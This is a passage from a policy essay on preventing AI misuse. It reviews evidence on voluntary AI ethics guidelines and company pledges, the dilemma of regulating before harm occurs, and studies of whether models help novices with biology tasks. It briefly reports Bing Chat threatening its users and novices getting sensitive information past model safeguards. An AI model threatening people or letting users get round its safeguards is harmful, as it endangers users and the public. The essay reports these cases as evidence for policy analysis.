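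Supporters reply that the restrictions need to cover only a few abilities. Hanke and colleagues expect their reviews to apply to a small fraction of biological models, and a chemist who fails a check could still use a chatbot for nearly everything else. The burden on honest researchers depends on how quickly a programme decides and whether it explains a refusal. If decisions take months, some researchers will turn to open-weight models, which have no such checks.

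## Do voluntary guidelines change what developers do?

Most usage policies and vetting programmes are voluntary, so they prevent misuse only if developers choose to follow them. Supporters of starting with guidelines expect that developers often will, while supporters of binding duties think competition will gradually weaken compliance. A fair amount of evidence bears on this disagreement, but much of it concerns what companies publish, which is easier to study than what they do.

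### What the guidelines contain

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines from governments, companies and researchers, and asked whether such guidelines affect decisions in AI development. His answer was "No, most often not." He based this mainly on a comparison of the principles with how the industry works, and did not measure anyone's behaviour. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines, but only about a third of the guidelines discussed military applications or dual use, the problem that the same technology can serve peaceful and harmful ends.

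In a review for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, *In the realm of paper tigers*, Haas and Gießler (2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 guidelines, or about 6 per cent. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports a much higher figure, about 30 per cent, from the Arizona State University database.

The gap probably comes from what each team counted. The Arizona State paper *Soft law 2.0* lists staff training, a dedicated budget and an internal committee as mechanisms, alongside checks by outsiders. A company that trained its staff in its principles would therefore count, even if nobody checked whether the staff applied the training. Only 12 of the 634 programmes were voluntary bans or moratoria, which are the most direct way for a guideline to rule out a harmful use.

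Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company publishes principles to look responsible without changing its conduct. Hagendorff argues that companies also use guidelines to persuade legislators that no specific laws are necessary. Angela Daly, a legal scholar at Strathclyde University, similarly told Tech Monitor that a sector that looks unregulated creates "much more appetite for regulation". Even the Arizona State researchers, who favour soft law, accept that programmes without incentives and mechanisms can look like ethics washing.

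People can reasonably suspect that a guideline with no enforcement doesn't change what developers do, but they can't confirm this by reading the guideline. A company might publish vague principles and still review its products strictly, or publish detailed procedures and ignore them.

### Why principles work better in medicine

By 2019, many AI guidelines had settled on principles much like those of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this resemblance was misleading. He thought principles influence doctors because medicine has a common aim, a long professional history, tested methods for putting principles into practice, and ways to hold people to account, all of which AI development lacked. Some of these gaps have narrowed since then.

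The lack of a common aim has changed least. Doctors have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first, while company managers owe that duty to shareholders, and AI companies still compete fiercely for customers. Copying medicine would also do little to prevent misuse, because a developer's closest equivalent to a patient is the user, and the victim is usually someone else.

AI developers now have a little more shared professional history. Mittelstadt found the codes of the main computing societies short and theoretical compared with the American Medical Association's, which doctors have been revising since 1847. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier AI in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks give a dozen companies a common starting point on catastrophic misuse,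 but they are still very new and contain little about everyday fraud or harassment.

Methods for building values into technology have improved the most. By 2019, researchers had tested them mostly in universities. Developers now use classifiers to block dangerous requests, and Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025.

It is still hard to decide when a principle requires such safeguards. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

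A doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise, but a programmer expelled from a computing society can carry on working. Companies face more legal pressure than in 2019, including the state lawsuits against OpenAI and a few laws that require safety frameworks. That pressure comes from binding law, so it tends to support Mittelstadt's view that principles need enforcement. He cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found that having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work unless the organisation made the code part of its culture and actively enforced it.

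### An experiment on programmers

The best-known experiment on a computing code of ethics had a similar result. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to see whether it does.

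Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas at work and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas came from real questions that programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

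The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 vignettes. Two students had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the background page, and excluding them did not change the result.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it. Twelve students also said they would. But when the researchers later asked the students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the scandal, and none of them had chosen to write the software.

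McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases might work better than giving them a code of ethics. This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal. Students who follow the news may differ from the others in ways that also affect their choices.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the code had to change roughly one answer in five on an evenly divided vignette for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general appeal. Participants only said what they would do, after reading the code once and with no manager or colleague to hold them to it.

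Earlier research outside software development had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Of the studies they cite, Susan Harrington's comes closest to misuse. In 1996 she asked employees in information systems about acts such as writing viruses, breaking into computers and bank fraud. Codes had little effect on their answers, and the tendency to deny responsibility for one's actions mattered more. That fits the earlier point that codes mainly help people who mean no harm.

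### Scoring the White House pledges

Individual programmers have limited power over what a company releases, so evidence about companies matters more. In July 2023, the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect, and they remained in place after the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI.

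Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

| What the companies promised | What Wang and colleagues found |
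|---|---|
| To have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous weaknesses | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every risk on the list |
| To share information about risks with governments and each other | All 16 had joined a forum for this, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a government body examine their models |
| To protect the weights of unreleased models from theft | The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero |
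| To reward outsiders who report flaws | The average was 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero |
| To help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | The average was 92 per cent, but companies whose models produce neither passed automatically |
| To report what their models can do and how people should use them | All 16 described their models' abilities, and all but Apple listed inappropriate uses |
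| To research risks to society and protect privacy and children | Only Google and Inflection showed that their safety teams had real authority |
| To apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |

Companies scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The low scores for protecting weights are the most worrying for misuse. Weights are the trained parameters that make a model work, and a thief who copied them could use the model without any of the developer's checks.

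However, a company that scored zero on a commitment may have kept it without saying so publicly. Wang and colleagues gave a point only if they found public evidence from the company itself, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights very well but reveal little about how, to avoid helping thieves. Some commitments also fit certain companies poorly. For example, a firm that mostly uses other companies' models has few weights of its own to guard.

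The scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The commitment was so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had changed anything, because the study doesn't establish what each company would have done without it. Every company described its models' abilities, for instance, but companies also do that to sell their models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety practices, averaged 74 per cent, while the others averaged 41 per cent. The forum may have helped its members improve, but it consists of large developers, which may have had more safety staff to begin with.

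Companies' own accounts give a broadly similar picture. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 *MIT Technology Review* article for which six of the seven original signatories described their progress. They had done more to test their own models by attacking them, mark AI-generated content and research safety than to share information or reward outsiders who found flaws.

### Promises that companies withdrew

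A company can easily keep a promise when it has no reason to break it. How it acts when keeping the promise would hurt its business is a better test, and two prominent developers have withdrawn promises in recent years.

Google published its AI principles in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the company did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. Google removed those promises on 4 February 2025. The Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reports that Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

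Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, did not mention the weapons pledge. Google explained the new principles by saying that AI had changed rapidly since 2018 and that countries were competing to lead in it. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security. Google would now judge each project by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This test is far less precise than a ban because Google does the weighing itself.

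The pledge lasted more than six years, but it's difficult to say what it achieved. The outcry that led to the pledge probably also led to the decision to let Project Maven lapse, so that decision isn't good evidence of the pledge's effect. The company changed the pledge once it no longer suited its plans, and nobody outside had the power to stop it.

Anthropic's withdrawn promise dealt more directly with misuse. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to stricter safeguards whenever its models reached certain levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

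On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It divided its other measures into those it would take whatever its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company in the earlier game that keeps its safeguards while its rival skips them is in the same position.

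Anthropic gave other reasons. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds proved too ambiguous to support a strong public case, and the federal government had moved slowly. A company might also be unable to implement the strictest safeguards on its own. The think tank RAND, for example, had concluded that nobody could yet fully protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

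Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they pointed out that the old promise had been weaker than many people believed. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. On balance, they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

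In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any AI developer's safety promises. The new policy relies more on openness. Anthropic will publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, but it calls the goals "nonbinding", grades its own progress towards them, and requires outside review of its reports only in certain cases. According to its own list, Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

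If Anthropic's account is right, a voluntary policy changed what a developer built. The company says it developed more accurate classifiers for chemical and biological weapons to comply with the policy, and it kept those safeguards when it dropped the commitment to pause. The rule that led to the classifiers was unusually specific, applied to a danger that was already close, and could be met without undue burden. The commitment to pause might have forced Anthropic to stop work while its rivals continued.

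### The chemical industry's experience

AI pledges are too recent for long-term studies, but the American chemical industry began a similar programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. The industry's trade association created it in response to a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. All the association's members had to adopt the programme, which included ten principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

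The programme set no emissions targets. Members chose their own goals, assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s it had not expelled a member for failing to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants that federal law required to report their toxic chemical releases. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products.

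Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies.

Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report a large improvement even though non-members were improving at least as fast. AI companies' progress reports have the same weakness, since safeguards may be improving across the industry for reasons unrelated to a pledge.

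King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership in Responsible Care as a "smoke screen". If outsiders can't tell a careful member from a careless one, the careless one gets the same boost to its reputation for much less effort. But the programme may also have done good that a comparison with non-members would not show. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that stayed out.

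In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that the industry had responded to the research by adding independent checks and a way to discipline members. He saw signs that these changes were working, including more members with systems for reducing toxic waste.

Later studies were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It found that certification, which became compulsory for members in 2005, had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents either.

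One possible reason is that an auditor can only check what a programme requires. If it requires a plan for reducing waste, a company can pass the audit with a modest one. The 2026 Joint Commitment could have the same problem, because its signatories agreed to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards. King and Lenox attribute the nuclear institute's better record partly to the regulator's backing.

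The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for similar companies outside Responsible Care, nobody can tell how much of that reduction the programme caused.

### How guidelines spread good practice

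Defenders of guidelines think that comparing signatories with other companies misses much of the guidelines' value, because a guideline can spread a practice or vocabulary to companies that never signed it, and then both groups improve. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies now use similar classifiers against biological weapons. Several governments later drew on these frameworks when they wrote laws.

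When several companies use a shared vocabulary to describe their models' levels of dangerous ability, an outsider can ask each of them the same question and notice which one doesn't answer. A code can also help an employee who wants to refuse an unethical task, because citing company policy to a manager is easier than raising a personal moral objection. McNamara's experiment couldn't detect either effect because its participants made their decisions alone.

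But guidelines can spread weak practices as easily as good ones. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own. Guidelines also cover problems unevenly. Hagendorff told Tech Monitor that there was broad agreement on values that had a technical solution, but that guidelines often severely neglected problems without one, including dual use.

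The more careful defenders of voluntary guidelines don't claim that publishing principles is enough. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, researchers who worked on the Arizona State database say that soft law works better when it has legitimacy and some credible form of indirect enforcement, such as pressure from insurers. Like Mittelstadt, they expect little from a guideline that nobody enforces. The two sides disagree mainly about whether insurers, funders and customers can apply enough pressure without a law.

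### A better test

To settle the question, researchers would need to measure conduct directly, before and after a pledge, at companies that signed it and companies that didn't. Suppose outsiders sent the same 1,000 harmful requests to models from both groups each time. If refusals rose from 600 to 850 for the signatories' models and from 600 to 800 for the others, the pledge would probably explain only about 50 of the signatories' 250 extra refusals.

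Even this comparison could mislead, because companies that sign may already be planning to improve, which would make the pledge look more effective than it was. If the pledge also influenced companies that didn't sign, it would look less effective than it was. With only about five frontier developers, one unusual company could change the result. King and Lenox could study thousands of plants because the law required them all to report their emissions in the same form. AI developers have no comparable duty to report misuse.

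To separate the effect of a code of ethics from the effect of enforcement, researchers could repeat McNamara's study with real programming tasks and add a third group whose members knew that a reviewer would check their work against the code. If only the third group behaved differently, that would be strong evidence that the checking mattered more than the code itself.

For the largest companies, the most useful evidence may be internal records of decisions that cost money. If the records show that a company delayed a profitable release only because its safety framework required more testing, the framework changed what the company did. Companies rarely publish such records, but California's case against OpenAI may make some public.

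## Can a rule be justified before the misuse has happened?

Nobody can count the victims of a misuse that hasn't happened yet, so legislators who want to prevent one have to rely on tests, forecasts and comparisons with other technologies. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

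Open-weight models are an extreme case, because the developer loses control of them on the day it publishes the weights.

Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with his answer to it. He advised societies to favour decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply, rather than trust in better predictions, and to keep several technical options open so that they never depended on one. This advice applies to rules as well as technologies, since a bad law can also be hard to undo.

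### The case for measuring the added danger first

Marginal risk is the added danger from a technology, compared with what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to open-weight models by comparing them with closed models and older tools such as web search.

The argument for measuring marginal risk first is that restricting open models gives up some of their benefits and can prevent only the harm the models add. Open models let outsiders study how AI works, help small companies compete, and allow a hospital to analyse patients' records without sending them to a developer. If an attacker can find the same facts on Wikipedia, taking away the model leaves him about as dangerous as before. Existing defences deal with part of the remaining harm, because a spam filter can catch a fraudulent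 email whether a person or a model wrote it. Legislators therefore need to know how much danger is left before they restrict a model.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for testing whether open models add to the risk of misuse. The researcher first identifies the threat and who is behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The remaining steps are to present evidence of added risk, judge how easy it is to defend against, and state the assumptions behind the assessment. Six of seven earlier misuse studies left at least one step incomplete. This didn't make those studies wrong, but none of the six could show on its own that open models had made society less safe.

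They then applied their method to two cases. They judged the added risk from software that automatically searches for security flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images to be considerable, because open models let non-experts produce images of specific people and there were already real victims. The method can therefore support action as well as delay. It also doesn't require waiting for a victim, since an experiment can estimate the added risk by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

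Others have used the idea to argue for waiting. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, similarly called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024.

### The case against demanding proof first

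Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both men and argue that such demands can prevent the evidence from appearing. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the available evidence is a biased sample because companies disclose what suits them and researchers study what they can easily measure. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced threats against its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.

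There is also no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues add that an industry facing regulation gains from delay and can prolong it by calling for more research. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Tobacco is an imperfect precedent for misuse that has not yet happened, because the people who delayed were ignoring existing evidence. Damage to the ozone layer is a closer precedent, since scientists predicted it before anyone detected it. Neither case shows that a particular warning about AI is correct,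 and a company that profits from delay may still be right about the evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge.

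They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute to study AI risks.

Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is easier to accept for a large developer than for a university laboratory. A duty to report also doesn't stop anyone from misusing a model in the meantime. But the two sides disagree less about process rules than their rhetoric suggests. Seventeen researchers who called for strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy also supported a registry, testing and incident reports. Casper and colleagues object that the seventeen gave regulators no particular role in these measures, so companies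 could decide what to reveal.

### The decision as an inequality

A rule is worth having if

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the misuse happens in a given year without the rule, *L* is the loss if it does, *s* is the share of that loss the rule would prevent, and *C* is the yearly cost of the rule, including the useful work it blocks. To measure marginal risk, *p* should include only the probability that AI adds. If an attack had a 1 per cent chance without AI and a 1.5 per cent chance with it, *p* would be 0.5 per cent.

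Suppose two people are considering a rule against biological misuse. They agree about everything except the probability of an attack. The figures are illustrative.

| | Sceptic | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI adds each year (*p*) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Loss from an attack (*L*) | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share the rule prevents (*s*) | 20% | 20% |
| Expected loss prevented each year | $20 million | $400 million |
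| Cost of the rule each year (*C*) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Decision | Reject it | Adopt it |

The rule breaks even at a probability of 0.5 per cent, and each of them reasons correctly from their own estimate. It is hard to tell which estimate is better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing about the wider dangers of highly general AI, have objected that nobody has past data to calibrate such estimates.

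Waiting won't provide that data quickly. The chance of five years without an attack is 99.5 per cent if the sceptic is right and still about 90 per cent if the worried person is right, so five quiet years would hardly show which of them is right. Waiting works much better for a common misuse such as fraud. If one person expects ten cases a year and the other expects 10,000, a single year of police reports will settle the argument. Demanding a record of real cases is therefore reasonable for frequent, moderate harms but close to useless for rare disasters.

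The same numbers show why a process rule might be worth having. Suppose a legislator thinks the two estimates equally likely. Adopting the $100 million rule at once would gain $300 million a year if the higher estimate of the danger is right and lose $80 million if the lower one is, for an average gain of $110 million. Now suppose she could first learn which estimate is right by imposing a reporting duty costing $10 million. She would then adopt the rule only if the higher estimate were right, and the average gain would be $150 million, or $140 million after the cost of the reports. Real reports would rarely give such a clear answer, and an attack could happen while she waited for them.

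People can also disagree about how much harm a rule would prevent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If attackers can switch to a model outside the law's reach, the rule might prevent only 4 per cent of the loss instead of 20 per cent. The worried person's expected saving would then drop from $400 million to $80 million, so even they should reject the rule.

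The three researchers want a broad range of defences and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Money spent on repairing software or preparing hospitals reduces the loss whichever model the attacker used. It also helps against ordinary criminals and natural outbreaks, so people can support it without agreeing on how much danger AI adds. But resilience can't replace every rule. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found few plausible defences against fake sexual images, and a victim can't easily recover from an image that strangers keep sharing.

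### What irreversibility adds

The inequality treats a decision as final, but some decisions can be reversed if they turn out badly. That possibility can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Suppose the public would gain $50 million if a developer released a model this year instead of next. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model makes possible a misuse costing $1 billion, which another year of testing would reveal. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model at the first sign of misuse and limit the damage to, say, $100 million. The expected loss is then $10 million, so early release has an expected net benefit of $40 million. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't limit the damage, so the expected loss is $100 million and early release has an expected net loss of $50 million.

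The extra caution is justified because it preserves the ability to change course, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. That is a reason to release a model in stages, with the weights last, but not to keep every model closed forever, because people lose the benefits of openness during the delay and testing may find nothing wrong.

Rules can also be hard to reverse. A rule based on weak evidence is easier to defend if it expires unless renewed, as the emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would.

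### How past warnings turned out

In 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen colleagues from universities, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report covered misuse that could arise within about five years, and several of its warnings have come true.

| What the 2018 report warned of | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Criminals imitate voices | In 2019 fraudsters reportedly copied a chief executive's voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company |
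| Chatbots win people's trust in long conversations | One studio ran more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps |
| AI automates more of the work of hacking | Britain's cyber security agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |
| Fake videos show political leaders saying things they never said | In 2022 a fake Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender |
| Attackers crash driverless cars or send swarms of thousands of tiny drones | No publicly known case |

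The 2018 report's warnings about deception and hacking proved the most accurate. These crimes need little more than a computer, and criminals were already committing them by hand. The physical attacks it described also required equipment and practical skill, which software doesn't supply. The report's main scenarios left out fake sexual images of private people. Kapoor and colleagues found that people had used open models to make vast numbers of these images by early 2024, well before the lawsuit over xAI's Grok. A rule based only on the 2018 scenarios would have missed one of the clearest harms.

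This record is encouraging for forecasters but doesn't prove that they can estimate risks accurately. The report gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether events described as likely happened more often than others. Broad warnings are also more likely to come true than precise ones. Predicting that criminals would use AI for fraud was much safer than estimating how much money they would steal.

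OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 came too early. In February 2019 the company announced the language model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People later used more capable models for the kind of deception OpenAI had feared.

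The delay kept researchers from accessing the largest version for about nine months. That was a modest loss for a precaution that OpenAI could end at any time. A permanent ban based on the same evidence would have been much harder to defend. False alarms may also make people take the next warning less seriously, a harm that the inequality leaves out.

Reassuring assessments can also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for security flaws. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The recent attacks with cheap open models don't refute that assessment, because they mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, but they are a good reason to repeat it. Kapoor and colleagues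 expected researchers to do so as models improved.

### Does AI help novices in biology?

Nobody can responsibly test whether AI helps people carry out a biological attack, so researchers study harmless tasks that need some of the same skills. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the existing studies were too few and too narrow to predict the risks of future models. Two larger studies followed, and their results support different conclusions.

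Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. For each problem, participants had either the internet alone or the internet and several leading AI models from mid-2025. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

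*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The researchers used a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models with their safety classifiers switched off.

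Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent and 12 per cent. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin, and generally got further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

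The two studies' results may differ because laboratory work depends on skills people learn with their hands, or because the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models were frequently wrong, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice held novices back, repeating the trial with current models might produce a different result. The 2025 figures are therefore little reason for complacency at the end of 2026, though they also don't show that current models make an attack likely.

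### Rules that wait for a test result

A conditional rule has the form "if a test shows capability X, then the developer must apply safeguard Y". Anthropic's original scaling policy was a voluntary version. People who disagree about today's danger can use such a rule to agree on what would change their minds. The sceptic who puts the yearly probability of an attack at 0.1 per cent might raise it to 1 per cent if novices with AI began completing the laboratory tasks as reliably as trained biologists. That is above the break-even point of 0.5 per cent, so they could agree to the safeguard in advance, since it would apply only if the test gave that result. The worried person gives up more, because they wanted the safeguard to start immediately.

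The condition has to describe something testers can measure. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous abilities before release, starting with those that could lead to a pandemic. They prefer this to checking models against a list of known pathogens, because a list goes out of date and can make people feel safer than they are.

A condition can also apply before the model exists. Hanke and colleagues point out that their second trigger for a review, training on sensitive biological data, requires less subjective judgement than predicting what a model will be able to do. The review would begin as a voluntary scheme and, if it proved valuable, effective and feasible, become compulsory for models that could cause pandemic-scale harm.

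Whether a rule can be justified before any misuse depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If a law required a safeguard only when a trial showed that AI helps novices, the laboratory trial wouldn't trigger it, because the range of plausible effects includes no help at all. If the law instead required the safeguard unless a trial ruled out a doubling of novices' success, the same trial would leave it in place, because the range also includes a doubling. A developer would therefore benefit from a small, inconclusive study under the first law, but would have a reason to pay for a larger one under the second.

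The choice of tester matters for similar reasons. A developer that tests its own model can stop before it finds the worst behaviour, or ask novices to use the model without teaching them how to get good answers from it. It may find low risk without cheating, since reasonable people can disagree about how hard to push the model. Outside testers have less reason to want that result, unless they depend on the developer for their next contract.

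The laboratory trial shows how researchers can take industry money and still produce a credible result. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before participants started work, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which trial group had produced them. A conditional law could require the same protections and let a regulator choose the tester.

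Getting the evidence quickly is harder. The trial lasted eight weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5 before it ended, and the results appeared the following February. A developer would have to delay its model for months to get such evidence, or release the model without it. One solution is to turn on a temporary safeguard based on a quick computer-based test, then use a slower laboratory trial to decide whether to keep it. The quick test would produce some false alarms, but the developer could remove a safeguard that proved unnecessary, whereas it couldn't take back the weights of a dangerous model after publishing them.

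## How medical and biological research guidelines became law

Scientists agreed on written limits for genetic engineering, human embryo editing and research on people before those limits had much legal force. The limits on genetic engineering became binding before anyone was known to have been hurt, while those in the other two fields became binding only after a scandal.

### Research on people

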